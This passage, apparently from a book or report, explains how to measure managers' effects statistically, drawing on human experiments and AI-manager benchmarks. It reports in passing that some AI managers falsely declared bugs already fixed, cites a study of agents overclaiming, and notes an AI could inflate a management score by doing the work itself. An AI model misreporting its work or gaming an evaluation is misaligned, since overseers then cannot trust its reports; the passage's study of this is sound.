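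This is good but not overwhelming evidence that managers matter in this task. When the researchers kept only the 90 managers put in charge by lottery, one version of the model gave an estimate of 0.18, which could easily be due to chance, and another gave 0.25.

An AI system could do well on this task without managing anybody, because the manager also solves problems. It could move itself to whichever module was behind and finish it alone. Adjusting for its solo score wouldn't fix this, since the weight of 0.21 was estimated from people, and the AI's solo score might be far above any in the data. An evaluator who wanted to measure management would have to stop the AI from solving problems itself.

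### What the better managers did

The researchers recorded a monitoring error if, when time ran out, anybody was working on a module at least ten points ahead of the weakest one, where more right answers added nothing to the team's score. The error rate was 13.3% under average managers and 7.1% under managers one standard deviation better. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a team whose weakest module is far behind has a low score and is also more likely to be recorded as making an error.

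Good managers also assigned people better at the start. Managers could see everyone's solo scores and had six ways to give three people one module each. Teams whose managers always started with the best of the six assignments scored half a standard deviation higher than teams whose managers never did. Workers also solved problems faster under some managers than their solo scores predicted, which Weidmann and colleagues interpret as motivation. This measure had the strongest relationship with the managers' estimated effects, but both figures also rise when workers happen to have a good round.

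Together, the three behaviours account for about 29% of the variation in managers' estimated effects. Software should be good at two of them. A program can compare six assignments instantly, and it won't get absorbed in a puzzle of its own and forget to ask for the scores. It is much less certain that a program can get a bored student to work faster.

### The people who wanted to manage

Before the team rounds, everyone rated how much they wanted to be a manager, from 1 to 10. In 20 of the 39 sessions, the people who most wanted the job got it, and in the other 19 a lottery decided. Teams under the keen managers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams under managers chosen by lottery, or about 0.10 lower after adjusting for ability and other characteristics.

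The difference of 0.13 is weak evidence. Its p-value is 0.09, which is probably too low because the standard error treats the teams as independent, although each manager led four of them. Accounting for similarity between teams with the same manager would raise the p-value to about 0.12, and similarity between teams in the same session could raise it further. The data are more useful for ruling out the opposite conclusion, since even with the larger standard error they are hard to reconcile with volunteers being better by more than about 0.03.

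Weidmann and colleagues suspect overconfidence. People who wanted the job overrated their own performance more than others did, and among the volunteers, those who described themselves as good with people tended to do worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

This matters for the choice of m′, the manager an AI system is compared with. In most firms, people become managers partly by asking to. An AI system that beats a firm's current managers might therefore manage no better than employees who never applied would, and the firm might get the same improvement by changing how it promotes people.

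### How much four teams reveal about one manager

Showing that managers differ is easier than showing which ones are good, as the studies of coaches found, and the Essex experiment makes it possible to say how much easier. Reliability is the share of the variation in managers' averages that reflects real differences between them:

reliability = s_a² / (s_a² + s_e²/k)

The researchers standardised the team scores, so their variance is 1. Managers account for 0.22², or about 0.05, which leaves about 0.95 as an illustrative value for s_e². Adjusting for members' ability would lower this value somewhat. With four teams per manager, the reliability is 0.048/(0.048 + 0.95/4), or 0.17, so about five sixths of the variation in the managers' averages is luck. A reliability of 0.90 would take about 177 teams per manager, or 44 hours of continuous testing at fifteen minutes a team.

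The experiment contains a rough check on this. The researchers estimated each manager's contribution from three rounds and used it to predict the team's score in the remaining round. When a manager's estimated contribution was one point higher, the team's score in the remaining round was about 0.30 points higher on average, with a standard error of 0.10. The reliability formula gives 0.21 for three teams, using the researchers' unadjusted spread of 0.28 for this test. The two figures are compatible, and both imply that most of a manager's apparent lead disappears with the next team.

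The simplest form of shrinkage corrects each manager's estimate by multiplying its distance from the average by the reliability. The manager whose four residuals averaged 0.30 gets an estimate of 0.30 × 0.17, or about 0.05. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the highest raw average among 186 managers will be about 1.5, which shrinks to about 0.25.

A raw average of a manager's results over four teams has a typical error of about 0.49. Shrinking it toward the average for all managers reduces the error to 0.20. But ignoring the results and assuming that every manager is average gives a typical error of 0.22, so results from four teams hardly improve the estimate.

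Shrinkage can also change the ranking when managers have led different numbers of teams. Suppose P averages 0.60 over four teams and Q averages 0.30 over forty. The reliability is 0.17 for four teams and 0.67 for forty, so the shrunken estimates are 0.10 for P and 0.20 for Q. Q is therefore the better choice, even though its raw average is half of P's.

Choosing which average to shrink towards is harder with AI managers. The calculation treats each manager as one draw from a large group whose spread the analyst already knows. A firm testing three configurations can't estimate that spread, and the spread among human managers may be wrong for AI ones. If two configurations share a model and the third comes from another supplier, the average of the three may not be a sensible starting point for any of them.

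Low reliability also makes management skill look less correlated with other measures than it is. Among managers chosen by lottery, the estimated effects had a correlation of 0.23 with scores on the Assignment Game, a fifteen-minute test in which the player assigns imaginary workers to tasks. Dividing by the square root of the reliability (√0.17, or about 0.41) corrects for noise in the managers' averages and gives a correlation of about 0.56 between test scores and true management skill. An average over four real teams has a correlation of only about 0.41 with true skill, so the test might identify good managers better than watching them manage for an hour. With only 90 managers, though, the corrected correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.

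The same correction casts some doubt on the study's most striking result outside the laboratory. Weidmann and colleagues looked up the careers of 73 of the managers on LinkedIn. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher in the experiment received 0.16 more promotions a year, when the average was 0.25. If only 17% of the variation in those scores is real, a standard deviation of true skill would correspond to about 0.39 more promotions a year, which is more than the average person gets. That is possible, but a small sample has more likely exaggerated the relationship. The researchers also counted a move to a similar job in a richer country as a promotion, and they had not registered this analysis in advance.

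### How many teams a comparison needs

Suppose a firm wants to find out which of two managers is better, and the true difference is 0.22. The power of an experiment is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. For 80% power, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the firm needs

teams per manager = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s_e² / difference²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With s_e² at 0.95, each manager needs roughly 308 teams. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many.

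Two people would each need 77 hours to lead 308 teams, and they would get better at the task or tired of it along the way. Copies of an AI configuration could lead all 308 in an afternoon, each starting from the same saved memory. The workers would still have to be paid. Two managers would require 616 teams of two workers, or 308 workers if each serves in four teams. At the £35 that Essex participants earned on average, they would cost just under £11,000, which is cheap for a firm about to put one system in charge of hundreds of employees.

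The firm could also compare the AI with human managers in general. It might recruit 77 of them, give each four teams, and give the AI 308 teams, the same total. The human average then also depends on which 77 managers it recruits, which adds a little noise and lowers the power from 80% to about 76%.

### A leadership test with AI followers

Finding hundreds of people who are free at the same time is harder than paying them. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether AI agents could replace the workers. They had 249 people each lead six teams of humans and six teams of agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. About half led the human teams first, and the rest started with the agents.

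The task was a "hidden profile" puzzle, in which a leader and three followers each held some of the clues needed to identify, for example, a rare fish and the virus infecting it. Some clues ruled out an option and others were irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the clues, divide the time between the two questions, and state how likely each option was. Sometimes the clues left two options equally likely, so the best answer was 50% for each.

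Leaders who did well with people mostly did well with agents too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after a correction for noise:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Part of this agreement comes from skills that have little to do with leading, such as typing quickly and solving logic puzzles. The researchers measured these "hard skills" beforehand and removed their influence, which left a correlation of 0.52, or 0.69 after the correction. The corrected figure means that the agents' test captures about half of the variation in how well people lead human teams, once hard skills are set aside. That is an impressive result for a test that costs $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human version.

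The test works with so few teams because leaders matter far more in this task than managers did at Essex. A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and a leader one standard deviation below average solved 10%. The leader effect was about 0.65 before the adjustment for hard skills and about 0.55 after it. The unadjusted effect leaves a noise variance of about 0.58.

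| | Essex task | Hidden-profile puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of manager or leader effects, s_a | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Variance of the noise, s_e² | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Reliability with four teams | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Reliability with six teams | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Teams needed for a reliability of 0.90 | 177 | 18 |
| Teams each to detect a difference of one s_a, with 80% power | 308 | about 30 |

The reliability of 0.76 fits the researchers' correction, since 0.52 divided by 0.69 is 0.75. But the large effect comes partly from the rules. All information passes through the leader, who also gives the answer, so a poor leader can ruin the team's result. Few workplaces give one person that much control. An evaluator can make a test more reliable by giving the manager more of the work, but the test may then be less informative about ordinary jobs.

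Emotion seems to matter less with AI followers. Leaders who used more positive language did better with human teams, but this relationship was about half as strong with AI teams. Skill at reading emotions also correlated slightly less with success when leading AI followers (0.37) than when leading humans (0.45), though that difference could be due to chance. Some leaders commented that strong human followers were better at filtering information and that they occasionally suggested a better way to approach the puzzles.

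People also work differently when their teammate is an AI. Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements in human-only teams or in teams with an AI agent. Working with an agent increased communication by 63% and reduced people's direct editing of text by 71%. The agents were teammates, not followers, so this is only indirect evidence about how people lead AI agents.

AI followers may also take a discussion in directions that people would not. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) tried to generate group discussions with language models, but the conversations took courses that never appeared in its human data. The study ended up using only discussions between people.

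### Why the test isn't yet valid for AI leaders

The correlation of 0.81 describes differences among human leaders, so it doesn't justify treating an AI system's score from leading AI teams as a measure of how well it would lead people. A person who asks clear questions and remembers the answers will tend to do well with both kinds of follower. But an AI leader can have a combination of strengths and weaknesses that no person in the study had.

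Suppose a leader opens every puzzle by telling its followers to list all their clues word for word. AI agents would probably comply at once, and the leader would then solve the puzzle perfectly. Human followers might paraphrase, leave out a clue that looks irrelevant, or get annoyed by the fourth such order. The leader would therefore get top marks with AI followers but mediocre ones with people. Human leaders who try the same approach still have to read and combine the clues under time pressure, so their scores also reflect other abilities.

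The followers might also suit some AI leaders better than others. If the leader and followers run on the same model, each may phrase things in ways the other handles well. This is the kind of match effect that distorts the two-way model's estimates. Followers running on a newer model might volunteer every clue before the leader asks, and then the test would hardly measure leadership.

To validate the test for AI leaders, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with each AI leading both human and AI teams. They would need many different AI configurations, because adding teams wouldn't make up for having too few. With five configurations, a measured correlation of 0.81 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.99. With twenty, the interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.92. The twenty would also have to differ from one another as much as the systems that firms will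 want to test, so twenty rewordings of one set of instructions probably wouldn't be enough.

Even a perfect correlation would establish only how the leaders rank. If every AI leader did exactly 0.5 worse with people than with agents, the correlation would be 1, but a firm that used the AI test to decide between software and a human supervisor could easily choose wrongly. Weidmann, Xu and Deming have also not yet shown that their test predicts human leaders' success in real jobs, and they call doing so a crucial next step.

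### AI systems in charge of people

The direct approach is to give an AI system a human team, as Zohrehvand, Doshi and Gulati did in *Generative AI Agents and Coordination at Work* (2026). According to *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), an AI manager coordinated human workers through communication alone in a pre-registered experiment, and the teams' performance improved. Pre-registration means the researchers committed to a plan before they collected data, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. The second paper shares an author with the experiment, and its summary gives neither the size of the improvement nor what the AI manager was compared with. The comparison matters because a gain over no manager would mean much less than a gain over a competent person.

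Other experiments gave the AI manager a much smaller job. In *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) randomly assigned teams of three to a human or an AI manager, presented as male, female or neither. The manager only chose the best performer for an extra award. Participants had no strong preference at first, but their views of the managers changed notably during the experiment. The follow-up experiments in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) had a similar setup. Three people discussed in a chat window which suspect had committed a robbery, and were told that an AI manager would evaluate them and pick the best player.

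These studies can show how people react to being judged by a machine, but not whether the machine manages well, because it only hands out a prize at the end and has no chance to improve the team's work.

A fuller trial could randomly assign teams to an AI, a human manager or a fixed rule. The AI would take the Essex manager's role, without a module of its own. The fixed rule might start with the best of the six assignments, then move someone to the weakest module every two minutes. If the rule did as well as the AI, the AI's conversation with the workers would add nothing to the score.

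Telling workers whether their manager is a person or an AI could change their effort, regardless of what the manager does. If human and AI managers both communicate by text, researchers can vary the label separately from the manager by telling some teams that their AI manager is a person and others that their human manager is an AI. This deceives participants, which many economics laboratories forbid. Researchers can avoid lying by telling every team that its manager may be a person or an AI. This measures the effect of the manager's behaviour when workers are unsure which they have, but not the effect of knowing that the manager is an AI.

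### What fifteen minutes leaves out

The Essex researchers arranged the teams so that people rarely worked together twice. This let them separate the manager's effect on a team's results from the workers' effect, but it left people little time to build or lose trust. A worker who resented an order in the second round had a different manager in the third. Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't measure how well managers maintain relationships or resolve conflicts.

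Over months, a manager can ease off when a worker is struggling and expect more effort later. Li, Li and Zhang (2026), in *AI v.s. Humans as Managers*, build a mathematical model of such a long-run relationship, in which effort is harder for the worker at some times than at others and only the worker knows when. They assume that a human manager can pick up on the circumstances and adjust, while an AI manager has to act on information that everyone can see. But an AI manager that exchanges messages with a technician every day might learn that the technician's child is ill sooner than a busy supervisor would. Experiments with fifteen-minute teams can't show whether human or AI managers respond better to such circumstances.

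Random assignment also replaces hiring. The Essex managers couldn't choose or dismiss their workers, and the managers in the grocery-store study seldom hired or dismissed anyone. The similar results from the laboratory and the stores therefore provide no evidence about hiring, the kind of decision that caused Luna the most trouble.

This design gives managers too little credit for training workers. If a manager spends two minutes of the first round teaching a worker a faster way to rotate shapes, the manager's team loses that time, and three other managers benefit in later rounds. Lazear and colleagues found that a boss's influence can last for months. A firm keeps most of that benefit, but repeated random assignment spreads it among the manager's competitors.

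The experiment also misses damage that appears later. The laboratory counts only consequences that arrive within eight minutes, so a manager's score doesn't fall if the workers are exhausted afterwards. AI managers also have weaknesses that take weeks to appear. Luna wrote a sensible attendance policy and then lost track of it, but might well have done excellently at Essex, because everything that happens in a fifteen-minute session fits easily into a model's working memory. Making each team last a month would expose such failures, but 308 teams for each of two managers would then require 616 months of teamwork, which only an organisation that already runs a great many teams could supply.

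## What is learned by giving the same AI workers to different AI managers?

When the workers are AI agents, an evaluator can run identical copies of a team under different managers. The evaluator first saves the starting state, including the files, the workers' instructions and memories, and the versions of their models. One manager then runs the team to the end of the task. The evaluator restores the saved state and repeats the task with a different manager, or with the same manager and different powers. This paired run comes much closer to the missing counterfactual than anything the lift company could learn about Northgate.

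Chance still affects both runs, and some things can't be restored between them. If the team emailed a supplier or searched the live web during the first run, the second run starts under slightly different conditions.

Pairing helps because a hard task is hard for both managers, so its difficulty drops out when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other:

variance of the difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

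Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the results under the two managers, and ρ is the correlation between paired results. If both standard deviations are 10 and ρ is 0.8, the variance of the difference is 40. With unrelated tasks it would be 200, so the evaluator would need five times as many runs for the same precision. If most of the variation comes from chance within each run, ρ is low and pairing saves few runs.

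### Crossing managers with workers

A paired run compares two managers in charge of one set of workers. In a crossed design, every manager model runs every worker model on every task, several times. Four managers, four workers, 50 tasks and five repeats make 4,000 runs. The analyst then fits

y = μ + manager + worker + task + manager×worker + manager×task + worker×task + error

where y is the result of one run, μ is the overall average, and each of the other terms is a constant for a particular manager, worker, task or combination. The manager×worker term is the match effect that distorted estimates from personnel records. A crossed design can estimate it directly, because every manager has worked with every worker and nobody chose the pairings.

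Suppose two managers, A and B, have these success rates with two worker models:

| | Worker X | Worker Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Manager B | 72% | 58% | 65% |

The two managers are equally good on average, but each is 8 percentage points better than the other with one of the two workers. A firm that uses worker X should pick manager A and ignore the average column. If it plans to replace its workers' model next year, it should expect to test its managers again.

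Before acting on a reversal like this, the firm should check that it isn't due to chance. The interaction is the difference between the two gaps, 8 − (−8), or 16 points. With 100 independent runs in each cell, its standard error is about 9 points, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Such an interaction has about twice the standard error of the average difference between managers, so measuring it as precisely takes about four times as many runs.

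If manager A leads by 20 points with weak workers and by only 2 with strong ones, the strong workers may have made the tasks so easy that no manager can lead by much. That can't explain a reversal, because a ceiling on scores narrows the gap without changing who is ahead.

Repeating each task shows how much of the variation in results is due to chance, but for a fixed number of runs, using more tasks measures the average gap between managers more precisely. Suppose the true gap between two managers varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance varies the score of each run with a standard deviation of 40 points. If each manager does 50 tasks five times, the standard error of the average gap is 4.6 points. If each manager instead uses the same 250 runs to do 250 different tasks once, the standard error is 3.8 points.

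The published evidence on fit between managers and workers is patchy. In *DCAS* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote better plans for a small worker model than the more capable Opus 4.5 did, with scores of 57.8% for Sonnet and 54.2% to 56.0% for Opus. One proposed explanation is that Opus's plans assumed reasoning the worker couldn't do, while Sonnet's spelled out the steps. Another is that the surrounding software suited Sonnet. The result looks like half of a reversal, which would be complete if Opus wrote the better plans for a stronger worker.

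*PEAR* (2025) tested combinations of several planners (managers) and executors (workers) and found that the choice of planner mattered more. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the system scored only about 30%, whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a strong planner, changing the executor made relatively little difference. A firm with a fixed budget might therefore spend it on the planner, but these models are from 2025, and the executors' tasks may have been easy enough for even the weaker executors.

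### Benchmarks that hold the workers fixed

Most benchmarks of AI managers test them with only one set of workers. *ClawArena-Team* gave 12 manager models the same small worker models for 258 rounds of work in 41 scenarios. Its overall score is the share of rounds completed, multiplied by the average of four measures of whether the manager gave workers suitable tools, files and models. Claude Fable 5 came first with 60.0%, ten models scored between 43.9% and 53.8%, and one scored 15.3%.

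The benchmark ran each manager only once, so it provides little evidence of how those ten rank. At the top, Fable 5 completed 192 rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 180, a gap of little more than one standard error if the rounds are independent. Fable 5's safety filters also blocked requests 124 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over for those turns, so the top result came from two models.

The scoring rule also affects the ranking. GLM-5.2 completed more rounds than GPT-5.5 but ranked below it, because GPT-5.5 was more careful about which tools and files it handed out. No manager did this well, since in every case workers opened fewer than half the files they were allowed to. A firm that worries about leaks might care more about this than about the ranking.

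Gemma 4 31B finished second to last as a manager, even though workers built on the same model did most of the work. Sharing a model may still have helped, because Gemma might have done even worse with other workers. *ClawArena-Team* warns that stronger workers could make up for a sloppy manager.

*SwarmBench* shows how much managers' rankings depend on the task. Ten managers directed a shared pool of workers on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The managers could not use tools or answer the tasks themselves, so unlike the AI manager in the Essex experiment, they could not have done the work alone. GPT-5.4 ranked first on six of the eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 came second at exploring a game map and at finding the causes of software failures, but ninth at collecting facts from the web into a table.

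*SwarmBench* also tested whether managers could learn about their workers, by summarising GPT-5.4's earlier runs into notes on workflows, practical tricks and each worker model's strengths, then giving it those notes. Its scores rose by between 0.25 and 6.5 points on the four tasks tested. Removing the notes about the workers lowered its scores the most. The same notes helped four other managers in 14 of 16 tests. Part of what looks like managerial skill is therefore knowledge of the particular workers, and a firm could write much of it down. But the notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so they may help less with unfamiliar work.

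Holding the workers fixed can also make an apparent difference between managers disappear. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had models play the board game Risk against the clock. Complete systems from different companies performed very differently, but when four planning models all used Gemini Flash to carry out their moves, they did not differ significantly over 32 games. Claude beat Kimi by only nine games to seven. Much of the earlier gap probably came from execution, but sixteen games are too few to show that two planners are equal. If one planner truly won 70% of such games, a match of sixteen would give a significant result only about a quarter of the time.

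*OrchBench* (2026) avoids this noise by replacing the workers with a simulation in which the same plan always gets the same result. The simulated scores correlate with real execution, so researchers can use them to discard bad plans without running real workers. The simulation can't show how a manager copes with worker behavior it doesn't include.

### Swapping a strong manager for a weak one

Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, changed the manager but kept the worker and the procedure the same. The tasks were real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a coding benchmark that runs a project's tests to check each fix. The manager read the report, sent the worker to look at parts of the code, wrote a plan and reviewed the result. The manager couldn't open the files itself. In early trials, managers that could tended to declare that the bug was already fixed.

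| Manager | Worker | Procedure | Bugs fixed | Approximate tokens per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Full | 124 of 200 (62%) | 67,000 |
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Works alone | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Review only | 106 of 199 (53%) | 33,000 |
| None | GPT-5-mini | Works alone | 101 of 200 (51%) | 15,000 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | Full | 21 of 50 (42%) | 75,000 |

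The last row covers only 50 bugs, so it needs a comparison on the same 50. On those, Sonnet's team fixed 32 and GPT-5-mini's fixed 21, so the manager effect of Sonnet over GPT-5-mini, with this worker and procedure, is about 22 percentage points. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval from about 3 to 41 points. Extra tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) can't explain the gain, since GPT-5-mini's team used slightly more.

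The weak manager multiplied the token count by five and brought no visible benefit. Liu also concludes that it did harm, because GPT-5-mini working alone fixed 22 of the 50 bugs, one more than with the weak manager. That difference could be chance, since in a small trial an identical configuration fixed five of ten bugs one time and four the next.

The table also separates the effect of directing from that of reviewing. When Sonnet only reviewed finished work, the team scored 2 points higher than the worker alone. Letting it plan and direct the work added another 9 points. But nobody ran GPT-5-mini as a review-only manager, so we can't tell from these results whether the full procedure helps weak managers as well as strong ones.

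With the same manager and worker models, results still depended on how strictly the worker had to follow the manager's plan. Teams fixed 26 of 50 bugs when the worker had to follow the plan exactly, 27 when it could use its own judgment, and 32 when it could use its own judgment on the first attempt but had to follow the plan exactly after that. The difference of five or six bugs is about half the effect of replacing the manager's model, which is another reason to evaluate the whole configuration rather than the model alone.

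### Taking away the power to send work back

An evaluator can also keep the same manager and change what it is allowed to do. Agachan and colleagues did this with AI teams that wrote business reports on gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. In the "hierarchical" version, the manager could reject a colleague's work and require a revision, up to twice per report. In the "flat" version, the manager passed the work along and could only comment on it.

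Each of 43 laptops went through both versions once, for 86 runs in total. The researchers assigned five language models to the roles at random and kept the same assignment for both reports on a laptop. The same five models later scored every report from 1 to 5 on utility (how practical and deep the analysis was) and writing clarity (structure, coherence and conciseness).

| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical | Difference |
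|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, 1 to 5 | 4.72 | 4.62 | d = 0.42, p = 0.009 |
| Writing clarity, 1 to 5 | 4.45 | 4.36 | d = 0.34, p = 0.030 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 | 3.30 | 5.03 | 53% more |
| Tokens | 49,370 | 74,781 | 51.5% more |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 | 34% more |

The reports were slightly better when the manager could not send work back. The average difference was less than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, or a d of 0.42, where d is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The extra tokens used when the manager could send work back are easier to interpret, because they came with no improvement on any measure.

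The figures also imply a correlation of only about 0.2 between the utility scores of two reports on the same laptop, so without pairing, the experiment would have needed about 28% more runs for the same precision. Using the same models in the same roles in both versions mattered more than the pairing, because otherwise one version could have had a stronger writer by luck.

To find out where the loss came from, Agachan and colleagues recovered all 77 drafts from the hierarchical teams. The writers' first drafts did not differ detectably from the flat teams' reports in hedging, length or vocabulary variety. In the 31 runs with a second draft, hedging rose by nearly two words per 1,000. A typical revision kept 88% of the previous draft, softened some claims and added qualifications. In the 11 runs where the manager never sent a draft back, the hierarchical reports scored no worse than the flat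 ones.

This is good evidence that revision caused the hedging. The evidence that it lowered utility is weaker, because the researchers compared drafts by counting words and did not have judges score them. Each revision request was associated with a 0.14-point drop in writing clarity, but about half of that drop disappears without three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision. The drop in utility was not significant. Managers may also send back the worst drafts, which would make revision look harmful even if it helped. Having judges score the first drafts would be a simple way to settle this.

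The managers also differed in slightly more than the one power being compared. The hierarchical manager read everything the team had written so far, while the flat manager saw only the latest piece and had to follow a fixed order. The similar first drafts suggest that these differences mattered little, but a stricter test would show both managers the same text.

Agachan and colleagues recommend letting managers send work back only for a problem they can verify, such as a missing section. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. On a stricter check of the laptops' specifications, 85 of the 86 reports got everything right, so managers had almost no factual errors to catch.

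### When the judges are also language models

The five judges in this experiment often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.08 to 0.17 for the parts of writing clarity and 0.22 to 0.30 for utility.

Part of this disagreement is harmless in a paired design. GPT-5.4 gave an average score of 3.86 and the others gave between 4.44 and 4.68, but a judge who is strict with both reports doesn't change the difference between them. When the researchers compared judges on those differences, the average correlation was 0.29. By a standard formula, the average of five such judges has a reliability of

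5 × 0.29 / (1 + 4 × 0.29) = 0.67

so the panel was a good deal more consistent than any one judge. All five preferred the flat reports on utility, and that result survived the removal of any one of them. The result on writing clarity did not always survive.

The judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. They all learned from similar text and human feedback, so they may all give lower scores to reports that use words such as "may" and "could". If a customer's complaint is weak evidence of a design flaw, the hedged report is better, but a panel with this bias would still mark it down. Adding a sixth model with the same bias would raise the reliability figure without fixing the problem. An evaluator could measure the bias by removing the hedges from some reports, changing nothing else, and having the panel score both versions.

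The study's check against human readers was too small to show whether they agree with the judges. Two people compared the flat and hierarchical reports on 20 laptops without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the flat report in 21 of 39 comparisons. One rater preferred it in 14 of 20 and the other in 7 of 19. These results are compatible with readers agreeing with the judges, having no preference, or mildly preferring the hierarchical reports.

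Scoring by running tests, as *ClawArena-Team* and SWE-bench Lite do, avoids shared taste. But it limits the evaluation to work that a program can check, and it can fail a thoughtful answer for having the wrong form. Human readers probably need to score at least a sample of reports, plans and advice.

### An organisation and the manager within it

Several experiments that appear to test managers actually test how to organise a team. The clearest case is Lattimer and colleagues' work on hard mathematics, where a phased organisation solved 78% of the problems and independent agents solved 35%, all using the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In the phased organisation, agents explored several approaches to avoid getting stuck on one idea, and a team checked each promising answer.

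The 43-point gain came from replacing one structure with another. It doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol manages well, because no other model was tested in its place. To measure the manager's effect, an evaluator would keep the phases and the workers the same and change only the model that makes the managerial decisions. If the phases fix nearly every decision in advance, that effect might be close to zero even if the structure is excellent.

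Out of 23 problems, the independent agents solved 8, a team of four solved 13 and the phased organisation solved 18. If each structure had one run per problem, the gain from 13 to 18 is less certain than it looks. Even if the phased organisation solved all 13 of the team's problems and five more, two equally good structures would differ that lopsidedly one time in sixteen. The gain from 8 to 18 is much harder to explain by chance.

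The best structure also depends on the work. Lattimer and colleagues found that the same ten agents sometimes did better as one group and sometimes as separate teams, with differences of up to 13 points.

An early experiment, from October 2025, supports the same conclusion. Masters and colleagues simulated 20 workflows and found that assigning every task at the start achieved more of the goals than letting GPT-5 manage step by step, with up to 100 actions per run. The advantage was largest in busy projects such as marketing campaigns, where it was 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1. In work with many documents and audits, the step-by-step manager kept to the constraints better, scoring 0.579 compared with 0.419. It was slow, however, taking 46.9 simulated hours on average, partly because later tasks had to wait for simulated human workers.

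Masters and colleagues also replaced GPT-5 with the older GPT-4.1 under the same conditions. GPT-5 broke tasks into parts 14 times as often and recorded 26 times as many dependencies between them, while GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and asked for progress updates. The amount of planning is a poor measure of a manager's quality, however, because GPT-5 did worse than the simple rule when it managed step by step, even though it looked more like a manager than GPT-4.1 did.

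*Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) used fixed rules instead of a managing model. Three agents answered a question independently, and a rule then determined whether they should revise, explore or stop. The rules followed three theories of human leadership: a "transactional" leader enforces a standard, a "transformational" one sets a shared goal and different lines of inquiry, and a "situational" one reopens discussion when the team disagrees. Every rule started from the same saved first answers, so any difference between rules came from the steps after those answers.

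Kwak tested three leadership rules with three models on four kinds of question, giving 36 results. Only two were significantly better than a majority vote on the first answers. Both came from Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms, where the first vote was right only 43% of the time. The situational rule raised accuracy to 51.3%, compared with 43.3% for open discussion without a leader. Across 300 answers, the situational rule corrected about 49 wrong majorities and changed about 23 right ones to wrong answers.

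This fits the idea that leadership helps only when a team is often wrong, could do better, and doesn't correct itself. But the positive evidence comes from only one of twelve combinations, and Kwak treats the idea as a hypothesis. For anyone buying an AI manager, the more useful lesson is that a majority vote belongs among the alternatives, because it costs very little and is hard to beat.

### Budgets, short tasks and obedient workers

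A managed team often uses more computation than the worker it replaces, and extra computation can improve results without any management. In Liu's experiment, the managed team used more than four times as many tokens as GPT-5-mini working alone. Four separate attempts by GPT-5-mini would have used about as many, and the best would probably have scored above 51%, if somebody could identify it. In a fair comparison, the unmanaged worker has the same budget. Money is usually a better unit for that budget than tokens, since Sonnet's tokens cost far more than GPT-5-mini's.

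A large budget doesn't guarantee a gain from delegation. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent improvement in accuracy when a model passed search tasks to other agents. Accuracy could fall substantially when the answers depended on events after the managing model's training, while the same model did much better using the search tools itself. *MS-Eval* (2026) found that delegation usually costs more and is worth the expense only when the manager delegates well.

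Delegation can help when there is too much for one agent to read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents the same files with planted defects and varied one instruction, which either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Each version ran 20 times in each of five scenarios. Agents with subagents read far more of the material and reported 69.6% of the defects, compared with 49.9% for agents working alone. Reading more also takes more computation, and the experiment does not show how a lone agent would do if it had the same amount of computation and was told to read everything.

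The tasks in nearly all these experiments are short. A laptop report took under five minutes, and all 86 cost about $48. AI teams already do much larger jobs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents reproducing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Managing a team of that size probably depends on skills that a five-minute report doesn't test, such as noticing that two groups are proving the same step. Evaluators can repeat the report hundreds of times, but few could afford to repeat the proof for every manager they want to compare.

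AI workers also do what they are told more readily than people do. The writers in the laptop experiment faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, yet almost all of them changed their drafts when ordered to. In Liu's experiment, GPT-5-mini carried out wrong plans round after round. A human technician might have objected, protecting the team from a bad manager, or resigned, making the damage worse. It is therefore hard to predict whether tests with AI workers overstate or understate the damage a bad manager would do with human workers, and managers may rank differently when they manage people.

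Evaluators could let AI workers refuse orders or leave the team, but how often the workers did so would depend largely on the instructions the evaluators wrote for them. A manager could then score well by behaving in ways those instructions favored, and its score would be weak evidence of whether Northgate's eight technicians would stay.

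## How should a shared result be credited to manager, workers and overseers?

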